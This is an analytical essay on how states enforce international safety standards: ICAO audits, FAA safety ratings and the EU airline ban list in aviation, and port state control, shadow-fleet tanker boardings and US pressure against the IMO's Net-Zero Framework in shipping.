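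ICAO's standards bind its members, but Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable. The state must notify ICAO of the difference between that standard and its own rules. When ICAO amends a standard, states have sixty days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members. Filing a difference is free and needs nobody's approval, but many states with differences never file them.

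Opting out has consequences under Article 33. When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, French officials accept Kenya's certificates instead of re-examining the aircraft's design or testing its pilots. Article 33 obliges them to do so if Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. One of the annexes applies the same rule to the air operator certificate, which is an airline's licence to fly commercially. Without this system, an airline serving fifty countries might need fifty sets of approvals. A state that falls below the minimum loses its right to recognition, whether or not it has filed a difference, and other states can then turn its aircraft away without breaking the treaty.

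Article 33 also limits what enforcing states can do. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and killed 273 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded American DC-10s and barred foreign ones from US airspace. European regulators soon cleared their own DC-10s to fly, but the FAA kept them out for several more weeks. British Caledonian and other foreign airlines sued. In 1981 a US appeals court ruled that the ban had violated Article 33 because the FAA, whatever its own doubts about the aircraft, could reject a foreign certificate only if the issuing state's requirements fell below ICAO's minimum.

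### ICAO's audits

ICAO uses its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which it made compulsory for all members in 1999, to judge whether a country meets the minimum standards. The auditors examine the country's regulator, which is responsible for checking the airlines. They assess eight "critical elements" of oversight, including aviation law, the training of inspectors, the licensing of airlines and the follow-up of known safety problems. The audit has several hundred questions, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

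A low score in an ICAO audit brings no penalty. ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting the holder of a licence or approval use it despite not meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international flights. Typically, a government has certified airlines without checking whether they can maintain their aircraft. ICAO gives the state a short time to fix the problem. If the state doesn't fix it, ICAO alerts the other members and publishes the concern. Each member then decides how to respond, and many do nothing.

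### How the United States rates other countries

The American ratings are older than ICAO's audits. In January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016) says that the agency then visited twelve countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, and set up a permanent programme in August 1992. Two-thirds of the regulators in its early assessments had deficiencies. The FAA began publishing its ratings in 1994, and the results helped persuade other governments that ICAO should conduct its own audits.

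An assessment usually starts when a foreign airline applies to the Department of Transportation for permission to fly to the United States or to carry passengers under an American airline's flight code (code-sharing). The department asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator is competent. The FAA sends a small team of inspectors and a lawyer, who spend about a week with the regulator working through a checklist based on ICAO's eight elements. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the team may visit an airline, but only to see how the regulator supervises it.

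If the team finds faults, the two governments hold final discussions, in which the country can show what it has corrected. The country then receives Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards or Category 2 if it does not. Failing one of the eight elements is enough for Category 2. The rating applies to every airline that the country certifies, including well-run ones.

Category 2 is a freeze. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* and its instructions to inspectors, FAA's *OpSpec A008, IASA Category 2 Operational Restrictions* (2025), set these limits on the country's airlines:

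- Those already flying to the United States cannot add routes or flights.
- They cannot add or swap aircraft on those routes. The FAA makes exceptions only for aircraft of the same model and configuration.
- Those not yet flying to the United States cannot start.

Existing flights can continue at their current level under closer inspection. An airline can also open a new route if it hires both aircraft and crew from an American airline or an airline from a Category 1 country. The rating does not cover the country's domestic flights or its flights to third countries, and American airlines can keep flying to the country.

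In its general description of the programme, the FAA limits existing code-sharing arrangements to their current level, but it has sometimes gone further. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, US airlines had to remove their codes from Mexican airlines' flights.

The freeze on aircraft can work against safety. Philippine Airlines bought new Boeing 777s while the Philippines was in Category 2, but had to keep using older aircraft on its American routes until the FAA restored the country's Category 1 rating in 2014.

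The 18 April country list in FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) has 84 entries. Only four are in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six small eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator.

States' legal power to exclude foreign airlines rests mostly on consent. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled airline needs a country's permission to enter. Bilateral air agreements usually add that either side may restrict the other's airlines if it finds their safety oversight inadequate, normally after consultation. These agreements thus make a technical standard a condition of market access.

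### The European Union's list

European governments acted after a series of crashes in the early 2000s killed many of their citizens on foreign airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, names Egypt's Flash Airlines and Colombia's West Caribbean Airways among the carriers involved. Some EU countries had banned airlines that others still admitted. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* replaced these separate decisions with a common list of banned airlines, which the European Commission first published in March 2006.

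The Commission can ban one airline or every airline that a state certifies. It considers accident reports, ICAO's audits and inspections of aircraft on the ground, which resemble port inspections of foreign ships. It also considers whether the airline and its regulator are able and willing to correct faults. An airline has the right to a hearing before a decision, and a committee of experts from the member states advises the Commission. In an emergency, a member state can first ban an airline from its own airspace and then ask the Commission to extend the ban to the whole Union.

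A full ban is harsher than Category 2 because the airline cannot fly to, from or over the EU, even on its existing routes. The regulation also has some effect on flights far from Europe. For example, a German tour operator that sells a holiday including a flight between two Tanzanian cities must tell the customer which airline operates that flight. If the airline is then added to the list and the customer no longer wants to fly with it, the operator must offer a refund or another route. Tour operators therefore have a reason to avoid listed airlines even where the EU has no authority.

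The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* reports that 154 airlines were banned from the EU in June 2026: 126 from sixteen countries with blanket bans, 22 from Russia and six individual carriers from elsewhere. Two more could fly only under restrictions. *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026), from the Rwandan news site KT Press, gives the same total for November. The total had been 129 in December 2024, when the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) announced a ban on Air Tanzania alone. Six months later the Commission extended that ban to all Tanzanian airlines and also banned those of Suriname.

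The United States listed Suriname in Category 1 in April 2025, two months before the EU banned all Surinamese airlines. Bangladesh, by contrast, is in Category 2 on the American list, but its national airline flies to Rome. The United States and the EU both apply ICAO's standards, so these differences come from what information each had and how each judged it.

Ratings also go out of date. Costa Rica held Category 1 from 1996 until May 2019, when the FAA downgraded it after a new assessment (Flight Safety Foundation, *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating*, 2019). The FAA wrote in the US government's Federal Register (2022) that an assessment is unreliable after two years unless the agency has regular dealings with the country.

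### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, after several years in which the number of budget airlines had grown much faster than the number of government inspectors. The auditors found that the Department of Civil Aviation had issued operator certificates without proper checks. ICAO classed this as a significant safety concern and published it in June.

Japan had already acted in March, because ICAO shares such findings with members before publishing them. Japan let existing Thai flights continue but refused new ones, including charters, and barred airlines from changing their aircraft. South Korea imposed similar limits. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 on 1 December after its own assessment. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems in certifying airlines to carry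 hazardous goods. On 10 December the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline, though it said it would keep watching.

The responses differed largely because each government faced a different risk. Japan and South Korea were where the new airlines wanted to expand, so a freeze on growth dealt with the main danger. Few Thai airlines flew to Europe, and European experts could question them individually. The United States had the least at stake, since Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles service in October and the downgrade stopped no flights.

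The Japanese and South Korean limits caused most of the harm. Airlines had to cancel charters for the April holidays, and NokScoot, a new long-haul budget carrier that had planned to grow in both countries, did not open its Tokyo route until 2018. The effect on the whole economy is harder to see. Foreign arrivals rose from about 25 million in 2014 to 30 million in 2015, partly because tourists were returning after the 2014 military coup. A few airlines bore most of the loss caused by the government's failure.

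In October 2015 the government replaced the department's regulatory arm with the new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). It hired the consulting arm of Britain's aviation regulator and made every airline with international flights reapply for its certificate. In September 2017 CAAT stopped international flights by airlines that had not yet been recertified. ICAO withdrew its concern the following month, and Japan and South Korea soon eased their limits.

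The American rating took far longer to restore. FAA inspectors returned in November 2024, final discussions followed in March 2025, and the FAA restored Category 1 in April. CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) reports that Thailand had to correct 36 findings from the new review. The Nation's *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights* (2025) gives the same number for the 2015 downgrade, so it is unclear how many of the findings were new.

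The FAA restored Thailand's rating seven and a half years after ICAO's decision. ICAO had only confirmed that the urgent danger was over, while the FAA required Thailand to pass on all eight elements. The delay probably also reflects low stakes, since the industry news service ch-aviation (2025) noted that no airline was flying between the two countries when the rating returned. United Airlines has since resumed flights to Thailand, but a Category 2 rating would not have prevented it from doing so.

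The American rating still mattered outside the United States. The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) reported that the upgrade would help Thai airlines expand in other countries, such as South Korea. Under EU law, the Commission must also consider whether another state has already refused or banned an airline. One government's decision can therefore lead others to act, which makes a penalty more effective but also more harmful if it was a mistake.

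### Do downgrades improve safety?

Thailand made reforms soon after foreign governments restricted its airlines, which is good evidence that the pressure worked there. The evidence for other countries is weaker. No independent study appears to isolate the effect of a downgrade on oversight or accidents, and most claims of success come from the enforcers.

Two-thirds of regulators were deficient in the program's early years, while 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022, a comparison the FAA cited in the Federal Register as "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". But the set of rated countries has also changed. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries whose airlines have had no service or code-shares to the United States for four years and whose regulators have little contact with the agency. Category 2 countries are especially likely to meet these criteria because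 their airlines cannot start new services.

If 30 of 90 countries pass and 40 of the 60 that fail drop off the list, the pass rate rises from 33 to 60 percent even if no regulator improves. Real improvement probably explains much of the FAA's figure, since Mexico, Costa Rica and others regained Category 1 after correcting faults, but the percentages don't show how much.

Crashes are so rare that accident statistics are little help in judging a single country's safety. A country with 200,000 flights a year and one fatal accident per million flights can expect a fatal accident every five years on average. Even if nothing changes, it has a 37 percent chance of going five years without one. If reforms halve the risk, that chance rises only to 61 percent. A researcher would have to combine data from many countries over many years, but better aircraft and warning systems have also made flying safer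 everywhere during that time.

The European Commission has been even more confident, calling the EU list "a success story from every angle" in a report described in *Checking the List* (Werfelman, 2010). At the time, the list had blanket bans on fifteen countries, compared with sixteen today. That comparison is a little unfair, because Indonesia and Kazakhstan have since left the list and other countries have joined it. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Sierra Leone have been on it since 2006, and after twenty years of exclusion they still lack adequate regulators. These poor states with small aviation industries fit the managerial school's view that such governments need money and training more than punishment.

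Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines had also been banned since 2006, came off the list in June 2026. ch-aviation (2026) reports that its regulator had recently suspended five airlines' certificates as part of its effort to have the ban lifted, leaving seven active. Reducing the number of airlines is a legitimate way to improve oversight, and it may be the only one a small state can afford, but it also means fewer flights for residents.

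The Commission argues that much of the EU Air Safety List's effect comes before any ban, because countries under scrutiny improve their oversight to avoid one. This is plausible but hard to test, as is the similar claim that governments reform to stay off FATF's grey list. Passengers add less pressure than the Commission suggests. In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, but just 12 percent check the list before they fly.

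### The Boeing 737 MAX and the leading regulator

The FAA also certifies the design of American aircraft, and other regulators have usually accepted its decisions after a limited review of their own. In 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading helped cause a Lion Air crash in Indonesia that killed 189 people.

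In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, a software fault in the Boeing 737 MAX could cause about fifteen fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the failure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

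China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Chinese airlines operated about a quarter of the world's fleet of the aircraft, so the decision had large commercial effects as well as sending a signal to other regulators. Indonesia followed within hours. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU's safety agency suspended flights of the aircraft. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on the morning of 13 March, and the United States grounded it later that day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

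Two similar accidents within five months, in a fleet of fewer than 400 nearly new aircraft, were enough to justify a grounding, particularly for the FAA, which had its own estimate of fifteen crashes. The agency argued that a regulator should act on data, and that nobody yet knew whether the two crashes had the same cause. But if they did, every day of waiting risked another crash, whereas an unnecessary grounding would have cost airlines some weeks of revenue.

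China may have had other motives, since it was in a trade war with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, the C919. Those motives are hard to rule out, but they cannot explain why so many American allies reached the same conclusion within two days.

The groundings were legally questionable because the 1981 ruling suggests that a state cannot reject a valid foreign certificate just because it distrusts the aircraft, and many of the governments barred foreign-registered 737 MAXs as well as their own. The United States did not pursue this objection, and had little reason to after it grounded the aircraft itself on 13 March.

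Foreign regulators then stopped treating the FAA's approval as sufficient. The FAA cleared the revised Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. The EU's agency did its own review and test flights before clearing it in January 2021. China issued its requirements for a return to service in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Congress also tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers.

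ICAO's audits would not have caught the flaw in the 737 MAX's software. They check whether a country has suitable laws, staff and procedures, and the United States has all of these. Finding such a flaw requires engineers who can challenge the manufacturer's own analysis, and only a few regulators have enough of them. Most of the governments that grounded the aircraft did not find the flaw themselves and only had to decide that they no longer trusted the FAA's assurance that the aircraft was safe.

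Grounding a single model was unusually easy enforcement, because each government could protect its own passengers while its airlines kept flying their other aircraft. No country barred all American airlines or gave the United States the equivalent of a Category 2 rating, although the failure lay partly in American oversight. A penalty of that kind would have cut off the world's largest aviation market and invited retaliation. Other states can therefore check the leading regulator, but in this case they acted only after two crashes and only against the aircraft model.

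### Commercial and political motives

Category 2 gives American airlines an advantage. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines could not add flights to the United States, but American airlines could add flights to Mexico. The African Airlines Association has argued that the EU's list damages the reputation of African airlines generally and sends their passengers to European ones. Twelve of the sixteen countries under blanket EU bans are African.

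The commercial explanation does not fit the wider pattern very well. None of the four entries in Category 2 in April 2025 had an airline that seriously competed with the big American ones, while China and the Gulf states were all in Category 1. So were all seven African countries on the American list, including Ethiopia and Kenya. The Mexican downgrade also hurt Delta, which owned part of Aeromexico and lost its code-share on Aeromexico's flights. Most of the African airlines on the EU list are small and would not fly to Europe anyway, so banning them wins European carriers few passengers.

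Political motives are harder to rule out. Russia and Venezuela were both adversaries of the United States when they were in Category 2. The FAA downgraded Russia in April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, and the EU banned most of Russia's large airlines the same month. But Russia had breached ICAO standards. After Western sanctions forced leasing companies to demand their aircraft back, Russia registered hundreds of them itself and let them fly without valid certificates of airworthiness. ICAO issued a significant safety concern that June. Sanctions had already closed American and European airspace to Russian aircraft, so the safety measures added little beyond a warning to passengers elsewhere.

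The United States has also downgraded friendly countries. Israel spent about four years in Category 2, during which its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, as International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1* describes. The downgrade is stronger evidence of good faith than any official statement, because the FAA gained nothing politically from it.

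Procedural rules also offer some protection. In 2022 the FAA announced that it would freeze a country's services as soon as it notified that country's regulator of a serious concern, before completing the assessment. It suspended that policy in August 2024 after outside questions and invited public comment on a replacement, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). In the EU, safety experts from many governments must support the ban, which makes it harder for one country to use the list against a rival. The experts unanimously backed the June 2026 update, according to the European Commission.

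ICAO's published audits are probably the best safeguard, because outsiders can compare them with a national rating. A downgrade that follows a significant safety concern, as in Thailand, is hard to dismiss as protectionism. A government with a good audit and a bad rating has a much stronger complaint, but it still has to take it to the state that rated it.

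## Shipping: port inspections, false flags and pressure against a new standard

A merchant ship on an international voyage flies the flag of the country that registered it. That country, the flag state, is responsible for making sure that the ship is seaworthy and its crew qualified. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets the standards. It has 176 members, and some writers on AI governance treat it as a template. Its best-known treaties, SOLAS on safety at sea and MARPOL on pollution, are legally binding. The IMO audits how its members apply them, but it cannot fine an owner, stop a ship or close a register.

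Many flag states have little reason to be strict. A Greek or Chinese owner can register a ship in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, which run open registries that accept ships from almost anywhere and earn fees on each one. Those three flags cover more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but never defines it.

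Suppose a registry earns $20,000 a year from an old tanker and orders a repair that would cost the owner $500,000. The owner can move the tanker to a less demanding flag within days, leaving the ship unrepaired and the registry without its fee. If the tanker later breaks up off Brittany, the oil lands on French beaches. The flag state therefore loses money by being strict and gets almost none of the benefit, which would go to countries such as France that have no say over the register.

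### What a port state can do

France can act when the ship enters a French port. Ports are part of a state's territory, so the state can set conditions for entry and send inspectors aboard. This is called port state control. An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and walks around the deck and engine room, then looks further if something seems wrong. The inspector sets a deadline for fixing small faults, but detains a ship with dangerous ones until the owner repairs them. The owner of a ship that could earn $20,000 a day loses $200,000 in a ten-day detention, plus the cost of repairs.

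Port inspectors apply the IMO's standards, much as aviation regulators apply ICAO's. A flag state cannot exempt its ships by staying out of the treaties, because SOLAS and MARPOL require their parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than any other ship. A ship whose flag state never joined MARPOL must therefore meet MARPOL's rules to unload in Hamburg. Treaties normally bind only the states that accept them, but Germany can impose these rules because it controls its own port.

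Ports also compete for cargo, so a strict port may lose business to a lax neighbour. European governments dealt with this by coordinating their inspections. In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. The public reaction helped produce the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which fourteen maritime authorities signed in January 1982. The memorandum is an agreement between administrations and creates no new treaty duties. It now has 28 members, including Canada and Russia, though the others suspended Russia in May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover most other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

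At first, each Paris member promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Since 2011, the members have used a shared database that assigns each ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, managing company and past inspections. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five to six months, standard-risk ships every ten to twelve months, and low-risk ships every two to three years. The database lets an inspector in Rotterdam see what a colleague in Algeciras found last month, and the longer intervals for low-risk ships mean that careful owners lose less time to inspections.

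The profile also covers the ship's classification society, a private company that the owner pays to survey the ship on the flag state's behalf. The quality of these societies varies widely. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from 2023 to 2025 inspectors detained ships for faults they blamed on the Norwegian society DNV in 26 of 18,350 inspections. For the minor societies that the report groups as "other", the figure was 35 of 342.

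The heaviest penalty is a ban from every port in the region. Under EU rules, a ship with one of the worst-rated flags already faced a ban after its third detention in three years, and the proposed amendment reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271* would keep that threshold. Members issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, 33 of them for repeated detentions and 11 for ships that did not go to the repair yard they had agreed to visit. The other was for a ship that sailed away while under detention.

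### The white, grey and black lists

The members also grade flags, using three years of inspections. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets two limits. If N is the number of inspections of a flag's ships, p the benchmark detention rate and z a margin for chance, the limits are:

black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

The members have set p at 7 percent and z at 1.645, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey.

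For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 7, the number of detentions expected at the 7% benchmark rate. The square root of 100 × 0.07 × 0.93 is about 2.55, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 4.2. Adding 4.2 and a correction of 0.5 to 7 gives a black limit of 11.7, and subtracting both from 7 gives a white limit of 2.3. Twelve or more detentions therefore put the flag on the black list, two or fewer put it on the white list, and three to eleven put it on the grey list.

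The margin for chance helps flags with few ships. Tunisia had five detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16 percent, but is only on the grey list. Saint Kitts and Nevis had a lower rate, 11 percent, but is on the black list because its 372 inspections make bad luck a much less likely explanation.

Forty flags are currently on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. Cameroon is last, with detentions in 44 of 138 inspections, and Tanzania and the Comoros are not far ahead. A place on the white list is worth money to a registry because only ships with white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk.

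FATF's members decide by consensus which countries to list, but nobody votes on individual flags in the Paris MoU. Latvia and Lithuania are on its grey list even though they are members. Politics could still influence decisions to detain ships, although one biased port would have little effect on a flag whose ships call at hundreds of ports.

The 7 percent benchmark is generous because the actual detention rate is well below it. Panama is on the white list even though its rate of 5.9 percent is worse than average. This should change on 6 July 2027. Members will then compare classification societies with the overall average rate and revise the grading of flags in a consistent way, according to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*. If flags face the same test, Panama and Liberia would drop off the white list unless their ships improve.

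Inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 60 percent of them. They detained the ship in 688 cases, or 4.18 percent, up from about 3 percent in 2019. The 19 bans were the most since 2019. The members looked for a single type of fault that could explain the rise and found none. Detention rates vary by type of ship, from 2 percent for container ships to almost 7 percent for general cargo ships, which are often small and old.

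### Accidents, and ships that go elsewhere

It is harder to show that inspections prevent accidents. Inspectors pick the ships that look most dangerous, so inspected ships may have more accidents than others even if inspections help. In a 2007 article in *Marine Policy*, Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses tried to correct for this by matching inspection records with casualty records and allowing for differences between ships. They estimated that an inspection makes a very serious casualty slightly less likely. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) found in Swedish records that inspectors tended to find fewer faults on a ship's next visit. Owners evidently repair the faults inspectors record, but this is weaker evidence that inspections prevent sinkings.

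Enforcers under the Tokyo agreement, which covers Asia and the Pacific, go further and consider its success proven because casualties have fallen and the casualty rate is strongly correlated with the detention rate, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But newer ships would reduce both rates even if inspections did nothing. The correlation also helps little in judging the Paris ports, where detentions have become more common since 2019. The increase may reflect worse ships or stricter inspectors.

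Some owners avoid the pressure by flag-hopping, moving a ship from register to register to stay ahead of inspectors or a threatened expulsion. Cariou and Wolff reported in 2011 that ships with poor inspection records were more likely to change flag or classification society. A ship's own history stays with it after a change of flag, because each hull keeps one IMO number for life and the shared databases use it. But the change removes the penalty for having a bad flag, at least until the new flag gets a bad record too.

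Owners can also choose their ports, within limits. A ship with grain for Hamburg cannot deliver it to Lagos, but an owner can put an old ship on routes where inspectors are lenient. Another study by Knapp and Franses, of more than 180,000 inspections, found that differences in detention between regions depended more on how each port treated faults than on the ships' age or flag, so owners can benefit from choosing lenient ports. It is unclear how many do this. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* reports that 9.07 percent of ships inspected in the Black Sea were detained, about twice the Paris rate on the same basis. Bad ships may have gathered there, inspectors may be tougher, or both.

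### Tankers that never call

Port state control cannot reach ships that avoid the ports that inspect. While under Western sanctions, Russia, Iran and Venezuela have exported much of their oil on ageing tankers with obscure owners, often called the shadow fleet. A tanker can load near St Petersburg, pass Denmark and France, and unload in India without stopping in Europe. The law of the sea lets foreign ships pass peacefully through a country's territorial waters and gives them more freedom further out, so Denmark cannot stop a tanker just because it is rusty or because the EU has put it on a sanctions list.

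The Paris members admit that these ships fall outside their system. Inspectors detained only 2.7 percent of the oil tankers they examined in 2025, well below the average for all ships. But owners of the worst tankers have good reason to keep them away from members' ports, so the figure is weak evidence about the tankers passing offshore.

Sanctions have made it harder for such ships to register legitimately. The EU alone had listed nearly 600 by the end of 2025, and many registries expelled ships that Western governments named. Some owners then moved to registries with looser checks. Others bought certificates from fraudsters posing as a country's register, or claimed a flag without registering at all. MarineLink reported that the Paris members began writing common guidance in 2026 on how to treat ships with fraudulent papers.

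A false flag is risky for the owner because it may leave the ship without a nationality. Normally, only the flag state can stop a merchant ship on the high seas. But Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets a warship board one if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless.

In April 2025 Estonia stopped a tanker called the *Kiwala* in the Gulf of Finland. The ship claimed to be registered in Djibouti, which did not confirm this. Inspectors found about forty faults, and Estonia released the ship about two weeks later, after its operators had dealt with them. In September French sailors boarded the same tanker off western France. It was now called the *Boracay* and claimed to be registered in Benin. Prosecutors charged the captain with refusing to obey orders, and Vladimir Putin called the boarding piracy. The ship sailed on within about a week. In January 2026 France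 boarded another tanker from Russia, the *Grinch*, in the Mediterranean and released it the next month after its owner paid a penalty.

The United States went further and kept the ships. On 10 December 2025 it seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela. The ship was flying the flag of Guyana, which said it had never registered it. Later that month the Coast Guard tried to board the tanker *Bella 1* in the Caribbean, but it fled into the Atlantic. Its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia registered it as the *Marinera*. American forces seized it with British help on 7 January 2026, between Iceland and Britain.

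Lawyers disagree about how much of this was legal. Article 110 allows a state to board a ship to check its nationality but does not specify what the state may do if the ship has none. American officials have long held that no state can object on behalf of a stateless ship, so any state may apply its own law to it. Others think a seizure needs a further legal basis. The United States relied on warrants from its own courts, which enforce American sanctions. The Security Council had not banned Venezuelan oil, so other countries had no duty to treat it as contraband.

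The *Marinera* is the harder case. Under the Convention, a ship may not change its flag during a voyage unless there is a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. The United States treated the tanker as stateless because its flag was false when the chase began. Russia could answer that entering the ship in its register was a real change of registry. The American position seems stronger to the extent that the new flag was only a way to escape a boarding already under way, but a pursuing state could easily abuse a rule that let it judge whether that was so.

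In the European cases, the legal grounds for acting against the ships rested mainly on their false registration. France could not have boarded the *Boracay* on the high seas over the origin of its oil, but doubts about the ship's nationality gave the navy grounds to do so. An owner can avoid this by validly registering the ship in a country that doesn't object to the cargo. Many tankers have moved to the Russian register, and by December 2026 Russia was speeding up registrations as the EU tightened its measures.

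If a tanker has a genuine Russian flag, other states cannot claim it is stateless, and boarding it is more dangerous. When Estonia tried to inspect the tanker *Jaguar* in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet crossed into Estonian airspace and the tanker carried on to Russia. Days later Russia briefly detained a Greek-owned tanker that had just left an Estonian port. A small state that enforces the rules alone has to expect such retaliation, which helps explain why France and the United States have carried out more boardings than Estonia.

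### The Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, 63 states on the IMO's environment committee approved a draft amendment to MARPOL called the Net-Zero Framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that it would have set two levels of targets for the emissions intensity of ships' fuel between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units" at a price that depended on how far it fell short. The money would have gone into a fund to help poorer countries switch to cleaner shipping. The framework would have set the first global price on any industry's emissions.

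The United States opposed the plan as a tax on its consumers. It could have refused to apply the amendment, but that would have protected few American importers, because most of their goods arrive on foreign ships that would still have had to pay. To avoid the cost, the United States had to stop other states from adopting the amendment.

It began by walking out of the April talks and warning of "reciprocal measures", and it repeated the threat in August in a joint statement by four departments, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. A week before the October vote it became specific. PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year* lists the measures it threatened against states that supported the framework:

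- barring their ships from American ports;
- visa restrictions and higher fees for their seafarers;
- extra port fees on ships that they owned, operated or flagged;
- financial penalties, including some tied to US government contracts;
- sanctions on officials.

American officials also threatened tariffs behind the scenes, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reported. Here a state used the threat of exclusion, which port inspectors rely on to make ships follow a standard, to prevent a standard from being adopted.

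On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the talks for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports 21 abstentions, including Greece and Cyprus, which broke with most of the EU. Both countries have large shipping industries.

The threats probably mattered, but it is impossible to say how much. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia would have supported a delay without them, and Greek shipowners had their own objections. Agreeing to wait a year is also easier than voting a plan down. Still, 63 states had backed the framework in April and only 49 voted against the delay, and the main change in between was the pressure. The motion to delay would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it.

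Some support for the framework returned when no vote was imminent. At the committee's meeting in spring 2026, researchers at University College London counted 59 states in favour of keeping it as the basis for talks and 51 that wanted to reopen it. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports that five countries had switched back to the framework and ten had moved from abstention to support, while two had gone the other way. The 59 states were a majority, but adopting a MARPOL amendment takes two-thirds of the parties voting, which would have been 74 of 110.

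Even a two-thirds majority might not have been enough, because states that register more than half of the world's merchant tonnage can block an adopted amendment by objecting in writing. This gives the open registries great power over standards that they have little reason to enforce. Liberia and Panama opposed the framework in 2026, and they are exposed to American pressure because many of their ships call at American ports.

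In April the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, joined the American delegation opposing the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework. The agency had not usually played a visible part in climate talks (Schuler, *FMC Chair Joins U.S. Opposition to IMO Carbon Plan With Warning*, 2026). DiBella cited a law that lets the commission fine foreign ships or bar them from American ports when foreign rules create "unfavorable shipping conditions". In November she put the framework's cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year and said that any alternative must have a single target and voluntary compliance (Ship & Bunker, *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"*, 2026). During the December talks the Financial Times reported that she had warned large flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original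 plan (carried by MarineLink, *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2026).

The committee did not adopt the framework at the December talks or resume the special session that was meant to vote on it. Delegates left with a three-page outline. Carbon Brief reported that the closing session had approved the outline, while the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told delegates that it was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Both may be right, since delegates can accept a paper as a basis for talks without accepting its contents.

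The outline already moves toward the opponents' position. It starts with a single target, though it allows for a second one later, and leaves the numbers open. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group of oil producers and other states. Because those investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target. Talks continue in April and October 2027. The rules could not take effect before 2029, and ships would probably not have to comply until 2030.

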